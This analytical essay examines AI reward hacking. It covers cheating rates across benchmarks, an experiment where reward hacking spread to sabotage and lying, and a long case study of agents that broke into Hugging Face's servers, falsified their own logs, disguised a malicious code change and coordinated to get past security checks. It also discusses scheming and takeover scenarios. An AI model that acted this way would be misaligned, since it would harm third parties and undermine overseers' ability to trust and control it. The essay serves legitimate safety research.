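A proxy counts as hackable if even one possible change in behavior would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, even if training would never produce that change and the loss would be trivial. Suppose the owner's proxy gives a cleaning robot 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.99 for the kitchen. This proxy is hackable because the robot could stop cleaning the kitchen and instead clean the attic 99.5% of the time, which would raise the proxy reward by 0.005 and lower the true reward by the same amount. But a robot that earns the highest possible proxy reward cleans all three rooms,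 which is what the owner wants.

The definition also counts switches in the other direction, from a policy that scores well to one that scores badly but would be better for the world. Skalse and colleagues note that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and in 2022 they thought designers had usually avoided it with some care. Their theorem applies to well-designed and badly designed rewards alike, so an engineer can't use it to predict which of two systems will fail. It does undermine the hope that a simplified reward will be safe whatever the agent learns to do.

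A later definition is closer to what engineers worry about. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward tend to rise and fall together. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one from 2022. The definition excludes trivial losses, but whether an agent counts as reward hacking depends on the choice of reference policy. The CoastRunners agent, for example, did worse than people who finish the race, but perhaps no worse than a boat steered at random.

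A proxy that works well at first may fail later. Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy for a while, then collapsed as training continued. Good early results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem, and no one can predict from theory alone when the true reward will collapse.

### Measured rates in 2025 and 2026

Serious study of how often models reward hack began when testers caught large language models cheating on software tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a task in which testers asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program. o3 wrote one that searched the scoring software for the answer, returned that answer, and disabled a step needed to time the work. When testers asked whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of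 ten.

The CoastRunners agent had no concept of what a race was for, so a better description of the goal might have corrected it. That remedy looks weaker for o3, because METR found that telling it not to cheat had almost no effect on one task. o3 also cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt presented the task as scientific research with real consequences, although METR admits that the model could probably detect that the story was contrived. Both cases fit the definition of reward hacking, but their mechanisms differ, so a lesson from one may not apply to the other.

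Other testers have since published rates that differ enormously. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, searched its logs for solutions that models had obtained by cheating. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined cybersecurity tests in which a model must find a hidden string of characters. All five models it studied tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) plants clues to hidden answers in most of its ten categories of work.

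| Tester | Tasks | Rate of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Standard coding and cybersecurity tests; successful cheating only | At least 0.1% and 0.3% |
| METR | A broad set of software tasks, o3 | 0.7% |
| AISI, as reported by The Decoder | Cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| *ImpossibleBench* | One set of impossible coding tasks, GPT-5 | 54.0% |
| *BAITBENCH* | Tasks with planted shortcuts, seven models | 20.8% to 76.1% |
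| Phan and colleagues | Ten categories of task, nine agents | 11.2% to 77.9% |

Much of the difference probably comes from opportunity. In a simplified form,

rate of cheating = share of tasks with an opportunity × chance of taking it

How often an agent cheats depends on how often it has an opportunity and how often it takes one. If one task in 100 offers an opportunity and the agent takes half of them, it cheats on one task in 200, but it would cheat half the time on a test that always offers one. Tests with planted shortcuts mainly measure how often an agent takes an opportunity, while searches of ordinary logs measure how often it cheats overall. Rates can differ widely even within one organisation's tests. METR found reward hacking more than 43 times as common on a set of AI research tasks as on its broader set, perhaps because o3 could read the whole scoring function in the research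 tasks. On one of those tasks, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

Testers also disagree about what counts as cheating. Phan and colleagues count opening a hidden answer file, even if the agent doesn't use the answer. *BAITBENCH* doesn't count reading the answers if the submitted solution gains nothing from them. METR counted some attempts to read answers that did not exist. Phan and colleagues also point out that an agent given an impossible task may reasonably conclude that the test is broken and openly try to repair it.

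A single model's cheating rate can also change with the test's setup. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 cheated at an average rate of 41.6% with Meta's own harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, and 96.6% with a general-purpose one. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating score in Phan and colleagues' comparison, but it cheated on 62% of the mathematics tasks and on none in five other categories. Rewording one sentence of a chess task sharply reduced cheating. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such tests, advises against pooling the results into one rate. It asks testers to report how many independent runs they made, whether the model could inspect the scoring code, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

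Comparisons between closely related models are more informative, because more of the setup stays the same. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested four pairs of models in eight settings. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. One setting was a customer service job in which a model can avoid bad ratings by not sending the rating link to angry customers. The second model gamed its task more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, which fits the theory that models learn to game tasks in training, since much of that training involves code. But some of the original models couldn't make enough progress on the harder tasks to cheat, so part of the increase may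 reflect greater ability to cheat rather than greater willingness.

### When cheating hides what a model can do

Cheating also corrupts measurements of ability. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

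| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The three estimates come from the same runs, but the highest is at least 24 times the lowest. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate ability, because the model might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding these attempts left no data for several long tasks, which matter most for this kind of estimate.

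METR considered none of the figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That seems reasonable, but METR was relying on a general expectation about AI progress to settle a question the test was supposed to answer. This method would make it hard to recognise a model that departed from the trend. OpenAI also had the right to approve the published account, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

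METR took some comfort from how open the cheating was, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. It added that it might worry more if future models showed much less cheating. Detected cheating would probably fall if models became more honest or if they got better at hiding it, so a fall alone does little to show which has happened. Phan and colleagues go further, writing that a low score on their test "is not evidence that an agent does not cheat". That is a little too strong, because an agent that repeatedly ignores planted answers is more likely to be honest than one that usually reads them, even if this reveals little about how it would respond to other kinds of temptation.

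### Does reward hacking lead to worse conduct?

A cheating program may do no more harm than a bad one. Safety researchers worry more that a model which learns to cheat will become untrustworthy in other ways. Anthropic tested this in an experiment published in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* adds that Anthropic had used these environments in developing Claude. The model went on to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to.

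The experiment shows that reward hacking can spread to other misconduct. Sabotaging a safety tool goes beyond earning points on a coding task, so the model had apparently learned something broader than a few tricks. But because the researchers supplied the hints, the experiment can't show how often a model would discover such hacks by itself. IBTimes UK reported in a headline that the model hid dangerous intent "70% of the time". A figure like that describes the model's answers to a particular set of questions, not how often a commercial chatbot hides its intentions.

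The effect also depended on what the researchers told the model. According to the headline in The Decoder, strict instructions against hacking made sabotage and lying more likely. A plausible explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking an explicit rule learns to break rules, while one rewarded for a permitted shortcut learns only the shortcut. If so, developers have some control over whether the misconduct spreads, and the experiment is not a forecast for every model that learns to cheat.

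Phan and colleagues cite a related Anthropic experiment from August 2026. Training in deliberately vulnerable environments produced agents that attacked other organisations' systems in simulations. The agents were still seeking a higher reward, but by more harmful means. A company could reduce that danger by removing the reward for an attack, but this would help less against a model that had come to deceive people for other reasons.

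### From a test score to a forecast

A firm that wants an AI agent to keep its accounts has reason, given Krakovna's examples, to ask how the agent could satisfy a check without doing the work, for instance by inventing an entry to make the totals agree. The theorem is a reason not to expect a simple score to rule out every such trick, so the firm should also inspect some entries. The 2026 tests can help it choose between agents if their tasks resemble bookkeeping. To estimate how many false entries to expect in a year, the firm would still need to know how often its work allows a shortcut and how often the agent takes one when it can.

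The tests don't show a simple trend either. In Phan and colleagues' results, two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the planted clues than three newer ones and acted on a smaller share of those they found. *ImpossibleBench* likewise found that more capable models generally cheated more, but that newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, also had the lowest rate of the nine agents in the later comparison. Training evidently matters as well as ability, so nobody can predict the next model's rate just by extrapolating from earlier models.

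The least certain step is the one from cheating on a test to causing serious harm. In 2025 METR called the cheating it had seen "relatively benign" and thought situations in which it would cause substantial harm were rather contrived. A year later, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Phan and colleagues report that OpenAI investigated and identified reward gaming as a contributing factor.

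## The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents: testing theories against one event

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without being told to. Theorists had warned since at least 2008 that capable AI agents would seek access and resources that their makers had not given them, so the attack seemed to test a general claim. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot". But the attack could also have come from agents that were only trying to get a high score, or from ordinary agents at a company that had missed its own alarms. It can favour one of these explanations only where they predict different events.

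### What the theories predict

In an early version of the warning, *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced systems of almost any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change, unless designers deliberately counteracted these tendencies. Even a chess-playing robot might resist being switched off and break into other machines, since both would help it win more games.

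The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea more carefully in 2012, as the thesis of instrumental convergence. He argued that, for a wide range of goals and situations, there are certain means whose attainment "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized", so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that the conclusion doesn't follow so easily. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He therefore separates three claims. "Goal Realization" holds that some means would help agents with many different goals. "Goal Pursuit" holds that many intelligent agents would pursue those means. "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" holds that they would pursue them so far that success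 would permanently disempower humanity. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens human existence depends on the last claim, and Thorstad thinks its defenders have mostly argued for the weaker ones.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give the thesis a mathematical basis. They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states, each with its own reward, and defined the power of a state s as

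Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from s. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have, so power is the agent's ability to do well, on average, across the goals it might have.

Suppose each state's reward is independent and equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. After shutdown an agent stays in one state forever, so its power is the average reward of a single state, or 1/2. An agent that can pick one of two states to stay in will pick the better one, which raises its power to 2/3. With ten states to pick from, its power is 10/11.

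Turner and colleagues proved that if one state offers a relabelled copy of every option that a second state offers, then the first state has more power than the second under at least as many arrangements of the rewards as it has less. They proved a similar result about which action is best. Suppose the rewards 1, 2 and 3 are assigned to shutdown and two other final states. Of the six possible arrangements, shutdown is best in two and staying on is best in four. With ten other final states, shutdown is best in one arrangement out of eleven. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

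Thorstad replies with a counterexample in which the shutdown state is replaced by "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and the outside world has ten, then by the same counting Dreamland is best in 100 of 110 arrangements. Either designers can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard all of Dreamland's states as much the same, in which case counting states is not a good guide to what agents will do.

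He also objects that counting possible values doesn't show which values an agent is likely to have. He was never close to becoming a criminal, even though most rearrangements of his values would have made him one, since there are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street. And an agent can avoid shutdown without wanting to disempower anybody.

These objections show that the theorem fails as a forecast, because a reward produced by training isn't a random draw from all the possible arrangements. Researchers still have to observe trained agents to find out what they do.

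Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that advanced systems will understand morality too well to go badly wrong. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and had to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research, and it answered no, giving the right moral reasons. This is evidence of moral knowledge, but the model may behave differently under pressure.

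Instrumental convergence also differs from scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims so it can pursue them later. An agent that pursues just a high score may lie, cheat and break into computers too, but it deceives only to raise that score, so its deceptions have no purpose once the test is over. A schemer would deceive the people who could retrain it or switch it off, and might behave perfectly on a test to win their trust.

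| Account | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | Agents gather access and other useful means, even on tasks unrelated to hacking | Agents leave useful means alone when they could easily take them |
| Score-seeking | Agents do whatever seems likely to raise the score, and deceive whatever awards it | Agents keep working when nothing can affect the score |
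| Scheming | Agents hide their aims from the people who could correct them | Agents discuss their plans where staff can read them |
| Engineering failure | Misconduct clusters where tasks are impossible and barriers weak | Misconduct is as common on solvable tasks behind strong barriers |

### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. Each task supplies a program with a known security flaw, and an agent must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, though they could install software from a shared store.

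Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour as outside researchers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how, on 8 July, an agent that had judged its task impossible left a request for help in the store. Other agents found the message and replied. Six hours later, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up the work, vetoed one another's plans and passed on notes when their own time was running out. For a while, one agent issued about a tenth of all assignments.

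On 11 July the group turned to Hugging Face, and about 700 agents joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, obtained internal credentials and copied four private code repositories. Because the attack harmed another company, it was an incident in the strict sense, whether or not the law required OpenAI to report it. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July, after an alarm about a further intrusion into its own systems.

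### Why they did it

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents hoped Hugging Face held clues to how the test's scorer worked. Early accounts, including one by Fortune (2026) in late July, had reported that the agents were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for solutions to the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scorer would check whether they had used the intended flaw. Many had been given tasks on which the intended flaw was useless, so they looked for ways to make a flag they had obtained by cheating look legitimate.

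OpenAI's version of the test didn't include this check. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

To study the agents' motives, the investigators had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
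|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive was the scorer for about 60 of them and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, and they consider the line between the two motives blurred. But the agents' conduct supports the same conclusion, because agents that already have every flag have little reason to steal a list of flags.

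Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. At least 20% showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts contain entries that an agent had falsified. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small tests. When agents explained why they wanted to tamper, they were always targeting the automated scorer. They often discussed how to get past automated security checks, but seldom how to deceive people. In one of the clearer exceptions, an agent wrote a harmless-sounding description of a malicious change it had proposed to Hugging Face's code.

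The agents knew that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative. But at most six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried.

This is a problem for Thorstad's argument from moral understanding. The agents could say what was wrong with the attack, much as GPT-4o could say what was wrong with spreading tumours, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours beforehand still joined in. A model's answer to a question about ethics seems to be weak evidence of how it will behave ten hours into an impossible task.

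### What six days at OpenAI could establish

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not cover the agents' earlier misconduct in training or the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. They also did not examine the questions that matter most to anyone applying the case to another system: how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

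OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published account, and it allowed at most thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also acknowledge that some of their drafting decisions reflected a worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

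The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and could not have read them in six days. They used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on the same model. It made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. When it reported on the disguised change to Hugging Face's code, it didn't say plainly that the change's description was deceptive. A second copy, asked to review the case, suggested that the first had been too harsh, because other agents had approved the change. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

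A year earlier, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan had set out what such an investigation needs in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025). They sort causes into three groups. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent. Contextual factors include the agent's task, its tools and the information available to it. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly. They say this term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind. To tell which causes contributed to an incident, investigators need three kinds of information.

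| Information needed | What the investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Transcripts with the agents' written reasoning, and the contents of the main message board | Almost a tenth of the agents' activity on the board, exact times for most actions, and certainty that every entry was genuine |
| System documentation and access | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, and the use of GPT-5.6 Sol | Any use of the research model behind about 95% of the agents, and a study of its training |
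| Information about tools | Data from the shared software store, which OpenAI extracted for them | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |

By this standard the logs were unusually good. News-based databases hardly ever contain an agent's reasoning, and the NTSB had no comparable record for the operator in Tempe. The largest gap is in access to the model. Ezell and colleagues recommend that investigators be able to rerun the same version under the same conditions after a serious incident. OpenAI had deactivated and locked away the research model, a sensible precaution that ruled out any experiment on it. As a result, nearly everything known about the system factors comes from OpenAI's account of its own training.

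Another problem is that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the investigators mainly received transcripts from those that had used the message board. If there were at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% used the board. Nobody outside OpenAI has studied the agents that never looked for it, or that found it and left no trace, though they would have made a useful comparison group.

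### Three readings of the attack

Someone who accepts instrumental convergence can point to the access and credentials that the agents acquired beyond what their tasks required. By OpenAI's account, some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began "pursuing capabilities that might be instrumentally useful to the collective". The agents also broke into other machines, as Omohundro's hypothetical chess robot did.

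This evidence is weakened by the setting, because the agents' assigned task was to gain access to computers. It is less surprising for an agent to go too far when told to hack than to start hacking during a chess game. Two smaller events in May are stronger evidence. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which it couldn't reach. It tried to break out through the software store and failed. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file about proteins left a note asking other agents for it. Neither task involved hacking, and each agent tried a method that would have helped with almost any goal.

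Self-preservation is on both Omohundro's list and Bostrom's, but agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs and could help only others. Most of these volunteers seem to have believed that they had already ruined their own chances, because the scorer would see that they had cheated to get the flag. "Our own utility maybe already near zero," one reasoned. Another agent, which still hoped to pass, put the danger to its task at more than 10% and cancelled its experiment. This is roughly what Bostrom's version implies, since an agent that values survival only as a means to a goal has no reason to preserve itself once it can no longer achieve that goal. But the thesis does not explain why such an agent would help strangers.

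Score-seeking explains more of the details. It accounts for the agents' obsession with the scorer, and for why they falsified records to fool a program while writing down their plans in full. It also fits the behaviour of the agent that had issued so many assignments. This agent hoped that Hugging Face's computers might be connected to the test. When others found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, whereas an agent that wanted power for its own sake would have had good reason to stay. However, its record ends soon afterwards.

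The help that agents gave one another is also hard to explain as score-seeking. Some agents wrote that sharing a discovery would not help with their own task, then shared it anyway. OpenAI suspects that they carried over a habit from other training, in which it rewards agents for working together. If so, the agents were not calculating at every step how to raise their scores or gain power.

On the engineering reading, the agents' aims matter less than the conditions OpenAI put them in. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from a security advisory firm, emphasises gaps in monitoring and governance, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs. OpenAI's own chronology bears them out:

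- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the software store. Staff repaired it and removed the access the agents had gained, but the managers in charge didn't grasp the significance of the message board.
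- On 7 July, the tests resumed. The agents had a new message board the next day.

This resembles what happened before Three Mile Island, when people also saw the danger but their warning did not reach those who could act on it.

The tasks themselves contributed. Before the attack, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

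(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Part of this is a selection effect, because an agent that solves its task finishes before it can join a message board. Even so, it suggests that agents with solvable tasks and a way to give up would have caused much less trouble. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe systems and hunt for hidden files became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training then reinforced those attempts.

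The engineering reading explains why the agents could attack Hugging Face, and partly why they had learned to try. But it doesn't compete with the other two readings as they compete with each other. In Tempe, Uber's lax supervision and the car's faulty software both contributed to the death. Here, better isolation would have protected Hugging Face without changing what the agents were inclined to do, and better training might have protected it even with poor isolation.

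### Which observations separate the readings

Likelihood ratios help show how much each observation bears on the dispute. The percentages below are illustrative, and readers who disagree with them can substitute their own.

| Observation | Hypotheses compared | Probability under each | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents attacked an outside company | Score-seeking or scheming | 30% and 30% | 1 |
| Agents wrote openly about cheating | Score-seeking or scheming | 80% and 20% | 4 |
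| Agents gave up their own chances to help others | Score-seeking or scheming | 30% and 40% | 0.75 |
| Agents gathered access during a hacking test | Goal Pursuit true or false | 90% and 60% | 1.5 |
| An agent tried to break out during a spreadsheet task | Goal Pursuit true or false | 60% and 20% | 3 |
| Unsolved tasks dominated the board | Misconduct depends on bad conditions, or doesn't | 80% and 40% | 2 |

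The attack itself does not help distinguish score-seeking from scheming. The agents' openness is the strongest evidence, and it favors score-seeking. Someone who began with even odds between the two, and treated the three observations as independent, would multiply those odds by 1 × 4 × 0.75, or 3, and end up 75% confident in score-seeking.

That result depends on whether the agents expected anyone to read their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues quote one agent that wondered whether its thoughts were logged, and suspect that training had taught the agents not to worry about this. A schemer that felt unobserved would write openly too. If the chance of a schemer writing openly is 60% rather than 20%, the ratio for openness falls from 4 to 1.33, the combined ratio falls to 1, and the three observations don't change the odds. Ezell and colleagues add that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always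 reflect how it arrived at an action. The most plausible conclusion is still that these agents were not scheming, but it is less secure than one might expect from the number of transcripts.

Most of the 700 attackers were copies of one model and read the same messages, so their decisions were far from independent and do not amount to 700 separate observations.

The ratio for the spreadsheet task also depends on how many such tasks OpenAI ran, which it hasn't disclosed. If it ran millions, the ratio is close to 1.

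Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is missing from the table because the observations from July provide little evidence for or against it. Agents could have broken into Hugging Face to learn about a scorer whether or not they would stop well short of disempowering humanity. The attack makes it harder to deny that trained agents will sometimes take access nobody gave them. Thorstad can accept that and still be right that the strong claim lacks a good argument.

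### Surprise and striking transcripts

Cotra wrote separately, in her own voice, about how wrong her expectations had been. She had imagined a few agents escaping independently, but found 1,200 of them cooperating. She had thought that reports of agents leaving one another notes might be garbled, but found several message boards. She had assumed that the agents were after the answers. She was also surprised by how willing they were to sacrifice their own tasks and how much effort they put into altering their records. The team didn't discover the alterations until the second-to-last day.

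Cotra felt that the attack was more than halfway between the cheating she knew of from six months earlier and a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to set up and maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. She argues that they could then recruit newer models, weaken the monitoring and gradually gain control of the company, which governments might by then depend on.

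Her surprise is good evidence that experts' picture of current agents was out of date, since few people knew the field better. It is weaker evidence for any particular theory, because a surprising observation doesn't change the odds between two hypotheses if both made it equally unlikely. Hardly anyone had predicted that 1,200 agents would organise themselves, whether they favoured score-seeking or feared scheming. The estimate of "halfway" also has no defined scale. The remaining steps in her scenario include sustained deception of people, which she acknowledges these agents seldom attempted. She replies that they could have attempted it if they had been worried about human investigators instead of a scorer. This general claim about what such agents could do may be true, but the record of July doesn't establish it.

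It is easy to read too much into the transcripts. One agent wrote "We've found other agents!" on discovering the board, and others spoke of the "collective", of altruism and of sacrifice. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues had warned about this kind of material a year before the attack, in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers had been charmed by anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. When Herbert Terrace reviewed film of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that Nim had mostly been imitating his teachers or responding to their prompts. Summerfield and colleagues thought that studies of scheming were repeating the old mistakes by attributing human traits too readily, relying on anecdotes and lacking a clear theory of what they were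 testing. They asked for explicit hypotheses and control conditions.

The warning applies to the Hugging Face transcripts because language models learn from human writing, in which people are excited to find companions in adversity and describe giving something up as a sacrifice. Agents may produce similar language without having anything like the motives behind it. The published excerpts are also a small selection from an enormous record, and an AI model that tended to favor the agents' point of view helped choose them.

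But the case rests on more than excerpts. The investigators counted messages, traced them to the agents that wrote them, and searched all the transcripts for attempts to deceive people. Several of the most important facts are about what the agents did: they had the flags, didn't rely on them, and went on to attack another company. However, the investigation lacks the control condition that Summerfield and colleagues asked for, and the event can't be observed again, whereas Terrace's apes could be filmed again.

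Researchers could give the same model the same impossible tasks in a properly isolated copy of the test, and truthfully tell some of the agents that the flag alone is enough to pass. Agents that are only seeking a score should submit the flag and stop. If they kept collecting credentials, that would count against score-seeking as an explanation. Researchers could also let other agents report that a task is impossible without losing marks, which would show how much of the misconduct came from having no acceptable way to stop. Both experiments need the research model, to which OpenAI has restricted access, or a close relative of it, and a much more secure sandbox than the one it escaped from in July.

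## Biological misuse: safeguards adopted before a catastrophe

The Hugging Face attack gave theorists a real event to argue about, but as of mid-November 2026 there appears to be no confirmed case of anyone using AI in a biological attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), an overview for the US Congress updated on 16 November, covers misuse of AI by scientists but mentions no attack. Developers and governments have still adopted safeguards against AI helping someone kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon, because the first clear proof that they were needed could be a catastrophe.

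Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides the nearest thing to incident knowledge. It describes five cases in which researchers got around the company's access rules and used Claude for work on viruses or toxins. The work could have served either medicine or weapons. Anthropic doesn't assert that the researchers intended harm, and it takes the cases as evidence of state-linked interest in such research, not of an imminent threat. None of them is an incident in the OECD's sense, because no harm is known to have followed. Yet the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that the researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". A forecaster who relied on that article would count the five ambiguous cases as weapons projects.

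Hindustan Times' *Wife used ChatGPT to try and poison husband* describes a lawsuit that doesn't provide the missing evidence either. The suit concerns one alleged victim, and prosecutors had dropped the charges for insufficient evidence.

### The argument as a chain

The case for safeguards depends on three conditions. Many people could die if a model gives someone useful help, that help removes an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped them, and they then make and use a weapon successfully. The argument fails if any of these conditions is never met.

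| Claim | How researchers can test it | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives useful help | Written tests, expert review of its answers | Whether a novice could get and use the same answers |
| The help removes a real obstacle | Trials comparing people with and without the model | Obstacles that the trial leaves out |
| The person succeeds and causes mass harm | No ethical experiment; only history and forecasts | How many people would try, and how often they would succeed |

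A simple formula shows how much depends on the claim that nobody can test. Suppose N people a year make a serious attempt with AI help, each would have had a probability p of succeeding without it, and the help multiplies that probability by r. Then

added attacks per year = N × p × (r − 1)

If people attempt five biological attacks a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success without AI, and AI multiplies that chance by 1.4, then AI adds one successful attack every 5,000 years on average. If the chance without AI is 1 in 100, it adds one every 50 years. A trial can estimate the multiplier, but not the number of attempts or their chance of success without AI. AI might also increase the number of attempts by encouraging people who would never have tried.

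History provides only a rough guide to these numbers. According to Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, the 2001 anthrax letters were the only fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point recalls that Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit after the attacks of September 2001, and suggests that officials who knew more about earlier groups' attempts might have doubted that al-Qaeda could carry out a large biological attack. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the AI policy institute GovAI, combines case studies of bioterrorism with forecasts and reference classes from other fields, so its estimates depend partly on the choice of fields.

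The lack of an AI-assisted attack so far is also only weak evidence of safety. Suppose AI has raised the rate of fatal attacks tenfold, from one every 40 years to one every four. The chance of seeing none between July 2025 and November 2026 would still be about 72%, compared with 97% at the old rate. Someone who initially gave the tenfold rise a 50% chance should still give it about 43%.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic acted on

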